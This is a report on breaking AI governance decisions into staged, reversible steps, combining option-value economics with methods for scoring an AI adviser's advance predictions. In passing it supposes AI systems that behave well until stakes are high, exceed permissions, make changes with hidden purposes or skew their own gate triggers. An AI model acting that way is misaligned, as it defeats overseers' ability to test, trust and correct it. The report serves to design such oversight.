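# Breaking High-Stakes AI Governance Decisions into Staged, Reversible Steps

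## Why staging is proposed for decisions taken on AI advice

Staging means breaking a large decision into limited parts and observing the effects of one part before choosing the next, as drug developers do when they try a compound on a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands. It is proposed for AI governance because governments and companies increasingly ask AI systems how to steer the development and use of AI. When a decision comes up only once, they have almost no way to tell whether the advice is good. Staging lets them test it while they can still turn back.

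An AI adviser is an AI system that makes recommendations to people who still make the decision themselves. Romania's digital minister, Bogdan Dumitru, uses several. Mediafax reported in *Ministrul Digitalizării are consilieri virtuali* that he told a broadcaster in November 2026 that AI agents search the country's laws for flaws on his behalf, but that he never lets them publish anything or act in his name.

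In other cases it is harder to establish how much AI advice officials take. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, has said that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. Yet *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) reports that his ministry, replying to a freedom of information request from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, said he had used none in his capacity as minister. In the United States, two Democratic members of Congress wrote to President Trump in October 2026 about his use of chatbots. Their letter, which FedScoop covered in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, cites press reports that he had asked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president. If those reports are right, Trump consulted a chatbot about an action that could not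 be reversed.

There is some reason to worry about the quality of AI advice. Marsh's team gave language models prompts like those officials might write and varied details such as which politician the answer was for. Changing only the politician sometimes reversed the model's assessment of the evidence, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an "evidence-based" answer. The tests were small, and Marsh does not claim to know how often this happens in real offices.

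### What one outcome can teach

Four decisions illustrate the stakes. A company may have to decide whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable computers can then use to run the model. It may have to decide whether to start a larger training run, the long computation that produces a new and usually more capable model. It may also have to decide whether to let a newly trained model do the company's AI research, including work on the model's successor. A government may have to decide whether to sign an international limit on AI development.

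If a government follows an AI adviser's recommendation on a high-stakes decision and things go badly, the result is only weak evidence against the adviser, because an excellent adviser that puts the chance of trouble at one in ten will still meet trouble one time in ten. A good result is equally weak evidence in its favour. The frequency of good and bad results over a hundred similar decisions would begin to distinguish good advisers from bad ones, but a government signs a given treaty only once.

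No one sees what would have happened under the option that was not chosen. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, models this with a government that decides and an opposition that advises. The public sees the results of the government's decisions but not what the opposition's proposals would have produced. If both sides simply choose whatever their information favours, the public cannot tell from the record whether following the opposition's advice would have left people better off. The same problem arises when leaders reject an AI adviser's recommendation.

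Strategic choices are also hard to validate until long after they are made, as *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) points out. Its remedy is to have people and language models record predictions about live business ventures before anybody knows the outcome, and to score the predictions later. That works for judging a forecaster, but it doesn't help leaders who have already acted on an AI's advice. By the time they can tell whether the advice was good, the model weights are on other people's machines or the successor model is running.

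States cannot reasonably rely on beta-testing during crises or delicate negotiations, according to *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), and governments are often unwilling to run the risks of improving by trial and error. This counts against trusting an untested adviser on a treaty, but it also suggests that staging may not always be available to test one.

### One-way and two-way doors

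The vocabulary for decisions of this kind comes from business. In his 2015 letter to Amazon's shareholders, published in April 2016, founder and then chief executive Jeff Bezos described some decisions as "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible". He called these "one-way doors", or Type 1 decisions, and wanted managers to make them slowly, with much consultation. He wrote that most decisions are "changeable, reversible" "two-way doors", and that individuals or small groups should make these Type 2 decisions quickly. Retail Week printed the full letter, and the Los Angeles Times highlighted the passage in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016).

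Bezos thought large companies become slow and stop inventing because they apply the heavy process meant for irreversible (Type 1) decisions to reversible (Type 2) ones. His Amazon letter of the following year, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, advises making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like to have, because mistakes do little harm to people who are good at correcting course. This advice is sound only where correction is possible. In AI governance, the more common worry is that someone will make an irreversible decision as quickly as if it were reversible.

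In this report, a one-way decision is a choice that nobody can undo, or can undo only with losses close to the original stakes. A two-way decision is one that people can undo soon and with little loss. Many choices fall between the two. Amazon allows for such degrees in a later shareholder letter, which describes walking back through a one-way door as "quite difficult (if not impossible)".

In a 2017 essay on the strategy of the effective altruism movement, Ben Garfinkel and a co-author treat reversibility as a matter of degree. They define the reversibility of leaving state A for state B as the reciprocal of the direct cost of returning to A, which is the cost of the switch itself, excluding benefits forgone in the meantime. If returning is impossible, the cost is infinite and reversibility is zero.

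For AI decisions, this definition must include time, because harm can keep accumulating until the reversal is complete. Let S be the loss if a wrong choice is never reversed, c the direct cost of reversing it, h the harm per week and t the number of weeks until people have noticed the fault and finished undoing it. The share of the stakes lost despite the reversal is then (c + h × t) / S. With S at 100, c at 2 and h at 1, a fault that takes three weeks to find and fix loses 5% of the stakes. One that takes forty weeks loses 42%, even though the reversal itself is no harder. This share gives a simple scale of reversibility, on which a decision can become less reversible as the weeks pass.

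| Grade | What going back takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Days, and a small fraction of the stakes | Taking a new model away from one research team |
| 2 | Weeks or months, and a noticeable share of the stakes | Abandoning a training run halfway and writing off the computing bill |
| 3 | Years, or a cost close to the stakes | Leaving a treaty after giving up the capacity that it limited |
| 4 | No return at any price | Recalling weights that strangers have already copied |

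Grade 1 is a two-way decision, and grades 3 and 4 are one-way. Garfinkel and his co-author add that people considering a hard-to-reverse step have usually never taken it, so they tend to know least about the options they could not take back.

### The tools

An AI adviser can suggest taking a decision in stages, though current systems seldom do. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a research note, imagines a chief executive of a leading AI company whose safety team has found worrying but inconclusive anomalies in a new model and wants a pause, while rivals press ahead. The note found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, given this and other scenarios, mostly analysed the question as posed and rarely challenged how the person was deciding. This is one person's judgement after a couple of days' work, and the note calls its conclusions very tentative.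 The note's preferred answer replaces "pause or don't pause" with a wider set of choices, including a 90-day pause for research into the model's inner workings, after which the company resumes if it has resolved the doubt and reassesses if it has not.

That suggestion combines several tools that are worth keeping apart.

A pilot is a small trial that people run mainly to learn and can abandon with a known loss. For example, a research team might use a new model for a month on a copy of the company's code.

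A phased rollout extends a measure or product to more and more people or uses, with checks between the steps. The decision-maker has already chosen the measure or product and uses the steps to catch faults before they reach everyone.

A gate is the point between two stages where the decision-maker continues, pauses or turns back depending on stated evidence. The decision-maker needs to set the gate's trigger in advance, because people who have worked towards a step for years will find reasons to take it. This is why the model answer in Forethought's note asks the chief executive to name a red line, and suggests publishing it.

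A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. This puts the burden of argument on those who want to keep the rule and guarantees at least one later occasion to review the results.

An option-preserving choice is the alternative that leaves the others open. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can still publish the weights next year, but once it publishes them it cannot go back to withholding them. By holding off, the company keeps option value, the gain from being able to decide later and with more information.

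A waiting period resembles a gate, but it depends only on time: a newly trained model may not be put to a given use until a fixed period has passed. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one for use inside AI companies. The developer would file a fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The proposal notes that the wait could instead last until the developer meets some condition. A fixed wait guarantees that testers have time to look for problems, but a bad finding stops the model only if someone has also written down what counts as bad.

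### An adviser recommends letting a new model do AI research

Of the four decisions, the one about research is the least theoretical. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its newly merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one at or near the highest capability so far) to improve later models. He recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. His concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable versions of themselves faster than people can follow. He said that models cannot yet do this without human intervention but may be able to in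 the near future.

Suppose a developer in that position has just trained a new model. Its leadership asks an AI adviser, an older model that the company already trusts, whether the new model should take over research work, and the adviser recommends that it should. The leadership can make a single yes-or-no decision, or it can ask the adviser to commit to a prediction before each gate. All figures below are illustrative.

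| Time | Single yes or no | Staged version | Prediction the adviser records beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | Every team gets the model, including the team that trains its successor | Only safety testers use the model | In 500 test tasks it exceeds its permissions at most twice |
| Week 4 | No change | One team uses it on a copy of the code, and people review every change | Reviewers reject at most 10% of its changes and find none with a hidden purpose |
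| Week 10 | Work on the successor rests on thousands of the model's changes | Half the teams use it, under a permission that lapses after 13 weeks | These teams finish at least 20% more experiments than the other half |
| Week 23 | The successor is in training | The leadership decides whether the model may work on its successor | The adviser gives a forecast for this step, with its earlier record attached |

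In the single version, withdrawing the model is grade 1 on the first day but probably grade 3 by week 23, because the company would have to find and redo whatever the model had touched, and the new successor might have faults that nobody knows to look for. The staged version keeps the decision near grade 1 for longer, but it does not make the last step reversible. It also takes 23 weeks to reach a point that the single version reaches at once, a delay that will matter to a company with close rivals.

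The leadership should set the triggers itself rather than base them on the adviser's predictions, because an adviser that favoured the project could make them more lenient by predicting poor results. Suppose the leadership decides before week 0 to hold if the testers find more than five breaches of permission, and the adviser predicts no more than two. If the testers find four, the model passes the gate, but the adviser's wrong prediction goes on its record. If the adviser had predicted about a dozen and the testers had found a dozen, the model would have failed and the adviser's record would have improved.

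Staging thus serves two purposes. It limits the damage of a wrong choice, because a fault in week 5 reaches only one team and a copy of the code. It also produces evidence about the choice, such as whether the model is fit for research, and about whether the adviser's forecasts hold. A company can get either benefit without the other. If it releases the model to everyone but keeps a careful log of predictions, it will learn a good deal about its adviser without limiting the damage from a bad choice. If it waits but nobody runs a serious test, it slows things down and learns very little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction, which describes only the first purpose.

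The two jobs can also conflict. A smaller, shorter stage can do less damage, but some faults appear only when many copies of a model work together, or when one copy works for weeks and remembers what it did. annawang expects these faults to become more common as models improve, and would therefore start the testing period at 10 days and possibly extend it to 90.

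## What it is worth to keep an option open

Making the decision about the new research model in stages delayed the developer by 23 weeks. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the developer can learn in that time and what it gives up by waiting.

Economists first worked out the value of keeping an option open in the case of land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wild area that people could develop now or later, without yet knowing how much they would come to value it unspoiled. Because development cannot be undone, leaving the land alone has a value beyond its expected benefits. People can still develop it later, using whatever they learn in the meantime. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

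This extra value exists even for a decision-maker who cares only about the average outcome. According to the OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis, it arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more before taking it.

### Deciding now or a period later

Suppose the developer's AI adviser recommends letting the new model work on its successor and estimates a 0.7 chance that the model is sound. If it is sound, the step is worth 100 to the developer. If it has a hidden fault, the developer loses 200, because the fault passes into the successor and the company cannot undo the damage. The expected value of committing today is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. Because this is above zero, the step passes a conventional cost-benefit test.

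Now suppose the developer waits one period and learns by the end of it whether the model is sound. A benefit that arrives one period later is worth 0.9 times as much. The developer will go ahead only if the model is sound, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63.

Waiting is better by 53, because it lets the developer avoid an expected loss of 60 and gives up 7 by delaying the good outcome. Most of the gain comes from the avoided loss, and improving the good outcome would only increase the amount given up by waiting. Economists call this the "bad news principle", a term from a 1983 paper by Ben Bernanke.

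The same arithmetic shows how confident an adviser would have to be to justify committing now. If p is the chance that the model is sound, committing now is worth 300p − 200, which is positive once p passes two-thirds. Waiting is worth 90p, so committing now is better only when p exceeds 0.95. If the adviser puts the chance at 70%, the developer is better off waiting, even though committing now would be better than never going ahead.

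Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel applied this reasoning to business investment in 1986, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* became the standard treatment. Their result, as Tewari (2026) summarizes it in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, is that a firm facing an irreversible investment with uncertain returns should generally require more than a positive expected value before committing.

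### Two meanings of option value

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities, depending on what they compare the 63 with.

Dixit and Pindyck compare waiting and learning, worth 63, with committing now, worth 10. Their option value is therefore 63 − 10 = 53, which the developer loses if it commits today. Environmental economists who follow Arrow, Fisher and Henry compare waiting and learning with waiting and learning nothing. A developer that waits one period, learns nothing and then commits anyway gets 0.9 × 10 = 9, so their figure is 63 − 9 = 54. They call this quasi-option value, and it measures what the information is worth to a developer that is already waiting.

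Fisher examined how the two values are related in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) and, in the version published in 2000, claimed that they were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005) found flaws in his proof in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a pure postponement value, the gain or loss from acting later without learning anything. In the example, the postponement value is 9 − 10 = −1, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 54 − 1 = 53. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, trace the disagreement to the assumption, built into quasi-option value, that no investment takes place in the first period. If delay caused no loss here, both values would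 be 60.

The gap is only 1 here, but it grows as delay destroys more of the benefit. Suppose waiting one period destroyed nine-tenths of the benefit (a discount factor of 0.1). Waiting and learning would be worth 7 and waiting without learning 1, so the quasi-option value would be 6, but committing now would still be worth 10. Someone who argues for a pause based only on the value of the information can therefore recommend a pause that loses more than it gains.

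### A pilot that catches half the faults

Waiting often doesn't reveal a model's faults. Suppose the developer would learn nothing by waiting but can run a one-period pilot at a cost of 15. The pilot detects a faulty model half the time and never flags a sound one as faulty.

The model is sound with probability 0.7, and a sound model always passes. The probability that the model is faulty and still passes is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the developer commits whenever the model passes, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.15 × 200 = 40, which is worth 36 today because it arrives a period late. Subtracting the cost of the pilot leaves 21, about twice the value of committing at once.

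| Course | What the developer learns | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | Nothing beforehand | 10 |
| Wait one period | Nothing | 9 |
| Wait one period | The truth, at no cost | 63 |
| Run the pilot | Half of the faults | 21 |
| Run a perfect pilot at the same price | The truth | 48 |

If the pilot exposes a share d of faulty models, it is worth 0.9 × (70 − 60 × (1 − d)) − 15, which simplifies to 54d − 6. This equals 10, the value of committing without a pilot, when d = 16/54, or about 0.30. A pilot that catches fewer than about three in ten faulty models is worse than no pilot, because the developer pays for the test, loses a period and still commits to most of the faulty models.

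False alarms also reduce the pilot's value. If a sound model fails the pilot with probability f, the pilot's value at a detection rate of one half is 21 − 63f. When f exceeds about 17%, the developer would again do better to commit immediately.

The pilot is also worth running only within a certain range of prior confidence. If it detects half the faults and raises no false alarms, that range is a chance of about 0.58 to 0.79 that the model is sound. Below it, the developer should drop the plan, and above it, the remaining risk is too small to justify the cost of the test.

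But if the truth would come out anyway, waiting would be worth 63, and even a perfect pilot, at 48, would waste money. The developer would learn by waiting, as time passes and other people publish their results. A pilot can be worth its cost when the developer has to learn by doing, because the technology's effects show up only in use. If q is the chance that the truth emerges during the period without a pilot, running one as well adds 27 × (1 − q) − 15 to the value of waiting, which is positive when q is below about 0.44. Tewari, an investor who models how firms adopt AI, finds that a pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of what the firm learns from it exceeds its cost.

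In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, a 2004 article on business strategy, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow argue that a firm has reason to wait when outside events will resolve its uncertainty, and reason to start, most likely in small steps, when only its own activity can do so. AI decisions involve both kinds of uncertainty. A developer can wait to see whether a legislature passes a liability law, but it will not find out whether its own unreleased model exceeds its permissions until somebody runs the model.

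### Thresholds when the value keeps moving

In many decisions there is no date on which everyone learns the truth, and estimates go on rising and falling for as long as anybody watches. Investment theory handles this by letting V, the value of what the decision-maker would get by committing today, move randomly over time, while the irreversible cost I stays fixed. The best rule is to commit once V reaches a threshold V*:

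V* = I × β / (β − 1)

β = 1/2 − (r − y)/σ² + √( ((r − y)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ² )

The interest rate is r. The payout rate y is the benefit that the decision-maker forgoes each year by waiting, as a share of V. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V. Because β is always greater than 1, the threshold is higher than the cost.

With interest and payout rates of 4% and a volatility of 20%, r − y is zero and 2r/σ² is 0.08/0.04 = 2, so β is 1/2 + √2.25 = 2 and V* is twice I. A step that costs 100 and would bring in 150 has a positive net value, but the decision-maker should still wait because 150 is below the threshold of 200.

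*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998), a working paper published as an article in 2000, applies the formula to a $2 billion policy against pollution. If the future were certain, the government should adopt the policy once each ton of accumulated pollutant does $16 of damage a year. With 20% volatility the threshold rises to $32, so at the current $20 the government should wait. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, a later note on the article, shows that its solution for quadratic costs is wrong but proves the linear case used for these figures.

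The threshold is sensitive to how fast things change and to what delay costs. With interest at 4%, the formula gives these multiples of the cost:

| Volatility | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.29 |
| 40% | 3.73 | 2.00 |

A decision-maker who forgoes 10% of the value each year should commit much sooner than one who forgoes 4%. Advocates of fast AI deployment can therefore use this formula to stress the benefits that society misses each year, and advocates of caution can use it to stress how uncertain the value is. The formula cannot settle their dispute, because nobody has the inputs. Analysts can estimate the volatility of an oil field's value from oil prices, but there is no market price for letting a model build its successor. The table is useful for the direction and rough size of each effect, but it cannot support a precise threshold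 for an AI decision.

### When waiting cannot be undone either

So far, delay has been the only downside of waiting. That assumption is reasonable for the developer, since an unused model does no damage. But while a government waits to adopt a protective rule, the harm the rule is meant to prevent may keep growing.

Pindyck describes two irreversibilities that have opposite effects on when to adopt a policy. A policy imposes sunk costs, such as scrubbers that power stations must buy and cannot resell, and these favour waiting until the need is clear. Pollution can also do permanent damage, so adopting the policy early brings what he calls a sunk benefit, which favours acting before then. A conventional cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it is biased towards acting too early or too late, depending on which is larger.

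Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, illustrates this by comparing adoption of a policy now with waiting ten years to decide. The policy again costs $2 billion. Each ton of pollutant in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year, and after ten years it will do either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Adopting now has a net value of $0.5 billion. Waiting, and adopting only if the damage proves high, is worth $0.087 billion more.

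That narrow result is easy to reverse. If 1% of the pollutant decays each year instead of the base case's 2%, more of the pollution that builds up during the wait remains, and acting now is better by $0.162 billion. Acting now is also better, by $0.098 billion, if the decay rate stays at 2% but the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost by reversing it later. Making the policy easier to undo strengthens the case for adopting it early.

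Greater uncertainty, however, strengthens the case for waiting in this model. When the two possible damage figures are $0 and $40 instead of $10 and $30, the advantage of waiting rises to $0.506 billion. The result comes from the chance that the harm turns out small and the government regrets having paid. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", the mirror image of Bernanke's.

Both kinds of irreversibility affect the decision about model weights. Suppose a government is considering a rule against publishing the weights of certain models, with illustrative figures close to the earlier ones. Without the rule there is a 0.3 chance of a harm worth 200 in today's terms, and the rule costs 30. Acting now is worth 0.3 × 200 − 30 = 30. If the government waits one period, learns whether the harm is real and imposes the rule only if it is, it pays 27 in today's terms, and only with probability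 0.3. But by then companies will have published some weights, which nobody can recall. If a share s of the harm has become permanent, waiting is worth 0.3 × (200 × (1 − s) − 27), or 51.9 − 60s. Waiting is therefore better than acting now only if s is below about 37%.

Whether keeping options open favors regulation therefore depends on which option would otherwise close. A company that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but if a government delays a rule, some weights will already have been released by the time it acts. Gibson and Tang, of Harvard Kennedy School, recommend treating AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, along with continued monitoring and a willingness to reopen decisions. They also think policymakers should err on the side of caution because some of the possible harms are near-existential. That advice fits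 Pindyck's analysis best where a government can lift the precaution at little cost.

### A pilot that nobody will stop

The value of 21 for the pilot assumes that the developer stops if the pilot exposes a fault. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, think that users of option theory take this too readily for granted. Real options are choices about plants, products and projects that resemble financial options. The holder of a stock option cannot influence the share price, can look it up at any moment, and faces a date on which the option expires. With a company's project, the staff can usually shape the result, nobody publishes the project's value, and no deadline forces a decision.

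Adner and Levinthal conclude that splitting one large payment into several small ones creates an option only if the firm can abandon the project after bad news. For that, the firm must decide beforehand what it will count as bad news and have somebody who will act on it.

Stopping a project is hard, partly because nobody can prove that it has failed. A disappointing trial shows only that one version did not work in one setting in the time allowed, so supporters can always propose another version, another setting or more time. An executive with a dozen projects holds a dozen options and can let one go, but the manager of a single project, in Adner and Levinthal's phrase, is the option, and stopping may damage that person's career. At one high-technology firm they spoke to, managers used the term "death row" for projects that the company had formally marked for closure but that kept winning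 reprieves.

In the running example, let u be the chance that the leadership actually stops when the pilot exposes a fault. The pilot, which still detects half the faults, is then worth 27u − 6. When u is below about 0.59, the pilot is worth less than committing at once, which is worth 10. If the leadership never stops, the pilot is worth −6, rather than the 21 promised in the business case.

Repeating a test until the model passes has a similar effect. Suppose a pilot fails, and the developer's team applies a fix that hides the fault without removing it, then runs the pilot again. If the two runs are independent, a faulty model passes at least one with probability 0.75, so the effective detection rate drops from 0.50 to 0.25. The pilot's value falls to 7.5 before counting the cost of the second run, which makes a pilot that was worth running worse than no pilot.

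As a remedy, Adner and Levinthal propose deliberate rigidity, with milestones, strict deadlines and a narrow brief, though this means losing some good ideas that a failed project might have led to. They also suggest a way to recognise organisations that really use options, which should abandon projects earlier and more often than others and tolerate failure better. The same test could be applied to AI companies. If every model a company has built has passed every gate, that may be because the models were sound or because the gates could never have stopped one.

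In one of the replies published with the article, McGrath and colleagues objected that a stopping rule fixed at the start rests on what the firm knew then, and that the firm should revise the rule as it learns. They listed other ways of ending a project, including changing the managers in charge, stating spending limits in public and separating the people who launch a project from those who evaluate it. They blamed management, not the theory, when firms stick with hopeless projects. Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, were more optimistic about organisations. They argued that because ignoring optionlike investments has bad consequences over time, organisations invent rules of thumb that counter the biases of their members. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, answered that their critics had treated a strategic trade-off as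 a problem of implementation. They argued that a firm that abandons projects efficiently has to give up some of what open-ended experiments would discover.

The critics have a good case in product development, where a failed product often leads to a better one and the firm can lose little more than its budget. Their case is weaker for an irreversible decision about AI. In the example, wrongly dropping a sound model forgoes 100 and wrongly approving a faulty one loses 200, so a rule that is somewhat too strict does less damage than one that people can talk their way around. Kogut and Kulatilaka's argument is also weaker here, because organisations develop good rules of thumb by surviving many similar decisions, and no company has made many decisions about letting a model build its successor.

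The objection about learning still applies, however, because a pilot may expose a fault that nobody thought to include in the trigger. A developer can allow for this by letting new evidence add grounds for stopping while forbidding anyone to remove the original ones. But each added ground makes the pilot more likely to reject a sound model, and in the example the pilot stops being worthwhile once that happens about one time in six.

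## What a stage can show about the adviser

The developer's calculations depended on one estimate from its AI adviser, a 0.7 chance that the new model was sound. A modest error in that estimate would have changed the right course of action, and the calculations can't show whether the estimate is reliable. A stage can provide some evidence of its reliability if the adviser predicts the stage's results beforehand.

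### Predictions on the record

Before the stage in which one team uses the new model for six weeks on a copy of the company's code, the adviser might record a 0.9 chance that reviewers will reject at most 10% of the model's changes. It should also record what would count against its recommendation, such as a rejection rate that climbs from week to week or a single change that doesn't match its description. If the adviser cannot name any result that would change its recommendation, no stage can test that recommendation. Someone outside the project should hold the entries and score them.

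An adviser that records its predictions for a live stage in advance cannot have read the result, because nobody knows it yet. Researchers often test AI forecasting on past questions instead, but the model may have seen the answers in its training data. For that reason *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, does not accept such tests as proof that any AI system has matched the best human forecasters. Telling a model to pretend that it does not know the outcome does not reliably solve the problem, according to research reviewed in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026).

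A probability is more informative than a yes or no. Researchers usually grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

An adviser can get a low score without knowing anything about the model it is assessing. If 95% of a company's models pass their gates, an adviser that says 0.95 every time will average 0.0475. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, therefore compares each model's score with the score that base rates alone would give.

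An adviser can also repeat other people's judgement. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters that supplies the current market price with some of its questions. Among forecasters with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 did worse than repeating the price, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of forecasters tested, which was 527. The leadership should therefore write down its staff's forecast, keep it from the adviser, and give the adviser credit when it disagrees with the staff and turns out to be right.

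### Eight successes in a row

Suppose that 90% of a good adviser's stage predictions come true, against 60% of a poor one's, and that the leadership starts at even odds on which kind it has. Each success multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. After n successes and m failures, the odds are

1.5ⁿ × 0.25ᵐ

and the leadership's confidence is the odds divided by one plus the odds. Confidence of 95% needs odds of 19 to 1. Seven successes give 17.1 and eight give 25.6, so the leadership has to see eight in a row.

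The table takes 60 days for each stage, the shorter of the waiting periods that Amodei recommended.

| Successes in a row | Confidence that the adviser is good | Chance that a good adviser gets this far | Chance that a poor one does | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 60% | 2 months |
| 3 | 77% | 73% | 22% | 6 months |
| 5 | 88% | 59% | 8% | 10 months |
| 8 | 96% | 43% | 2% | 16 months |

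Most good advisers will therefore fail at least once before they reach the eighth stage. Making up for a failure takes four successes, because three multiply the odds by only 3.4. An adviser with one failure needs eleven successes, for a total of twelve stages over about two years. On average, a good adviser needs about fourteen stages to reach 95%, which takes more than two years, and the leadership has to weigh that time against the drawbacks of delay.

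The staged plan for the new research model had only three scored predictions before the decision about the successor. If all three came true, the leadership's confidence in its adviser would rise from 50% to 77%. A sceptical leadership that started at 20% would reach 46%.

Asking for many predictions at each gate would speed this up most if the predictions were independent. Eight independent predictions about a single stage would provide as much evidence in 60 days as eight stages do in sixteen months. But predictions about the same model, in the same weeks, with the same reviewers, tend to come true or fail together, and eight that always do so provide little more evidence than one.

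### When a good record proves little

A poor adviser may do as well as a good one on small stages, because limited trials under close supervision usually go smoothly and anyone can predict that. If the poor adviser's success rate rises from 60% to 80%, the leadership needs 25 successes in a row, which would take four years, to be 95% confident that its adviser is good. If the rate rises to 90%, the same as the good adviser's, the results never change the odds.

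Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, tested language-model methods for predicting how people behave in experiments and found that some rely on accidental patterns in the data. These methods pass the standard checks but fail badly under new experimental conditions, sometimes predicting the opposite of the true relationship. An adviser could also behave well until the stakes are high, and no number of low-stakes stages would reveal this.

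The leadership can partly address this by asking for predictions that a poor adviser would usually get wrong. Suppose a good adviser gets such predictions right 70% of the time and a poor one 20%. Each success multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by 3.5, and three in a row bring the leadership's confidence to 98%. A good adviser fails more often than before, but each failure lowers that confidence less. With one failure and four successes, the leadership is still 98% confident, after five stages instead of twelve.

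All the stages may also have succeeded for the same reason, such as an unusually careful team reviewing every change or a gap in the monitoring software hiding the same fault each time. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a shared cause like this makes every prediction appear correct, whoever made it. The probability of eight successes is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.43 = 0.49 for a good adviser and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.017 = 0.115 for a poor one. The odds that the adviser is good are only 4.2 to 1, which corresponds to 81% confidence.

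Confidence peaks at 81% and then falls as the run of successes grows, because a very long perfect record increasingly suggests that the stages were easy. A failure after eight successes would raise confidence to 86%, since it rules out the easy condition. The developer can reduce this problem from the start by varying the reviewers, tasks and monitoring between stages.

The stages may also measure a different skill from the one the decision requires. Reviewers count rejected changes and completed experiments, but the leadership needs to know whether a hidden fault will pass into the successor. Suppose an adviser that predicts stages well has a 60% chance of judging the successor question well, and one that predicts them poorly has a 40% chance. After eight successes, the leadership can be only 59% confident in the adviser's judgment of the successor question. This would be true even if effects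 seen in small trials always carried over to large ones, because the adviser's skill must also carry over from stage predictions to the successor question. In a rehearsal closer to the real decision, the developer could plant a known fault in a small model, let that model help train another, and ask the adviser to predict whether the fault will pass on.

### Forecasts of trials, policies and events

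How far a real adviser is from the example's 90% and 60% depends on the kind of question, and researchers have tested several kinds. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. They compared the simulated answers across each experiment's conditions to predict 476 effects. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, and was at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

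The version that *Nature* published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and adds qualifications. The predictions systematically overestimated effect sizes. On 15 megastudies, large studies that test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled experts. An adviser that overestimates in this way could correctly pick which of two teams will gain more from a new model and still predict far too large a gain.

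*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested whether language models could forecast the results of field experiments, which vary something that people meet in ordinary life. According to *The AI interviewer*, an article on language models as interviewers, the forecasts were about 78% accurate over 276 field experiments in economics. The same article reports that when Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people, the model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

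The most careful test so far is by Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*. She gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their trials, and scored each model only on results first made public after its knowledge cutoff. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was scored on only the 862 questions from papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual spread of the outcome between people).

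That figure slightly overstates the model's skill, because most effects in such trials are small and predicting no effect is rarely far off. Comparing the model with simple rules is more informative. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

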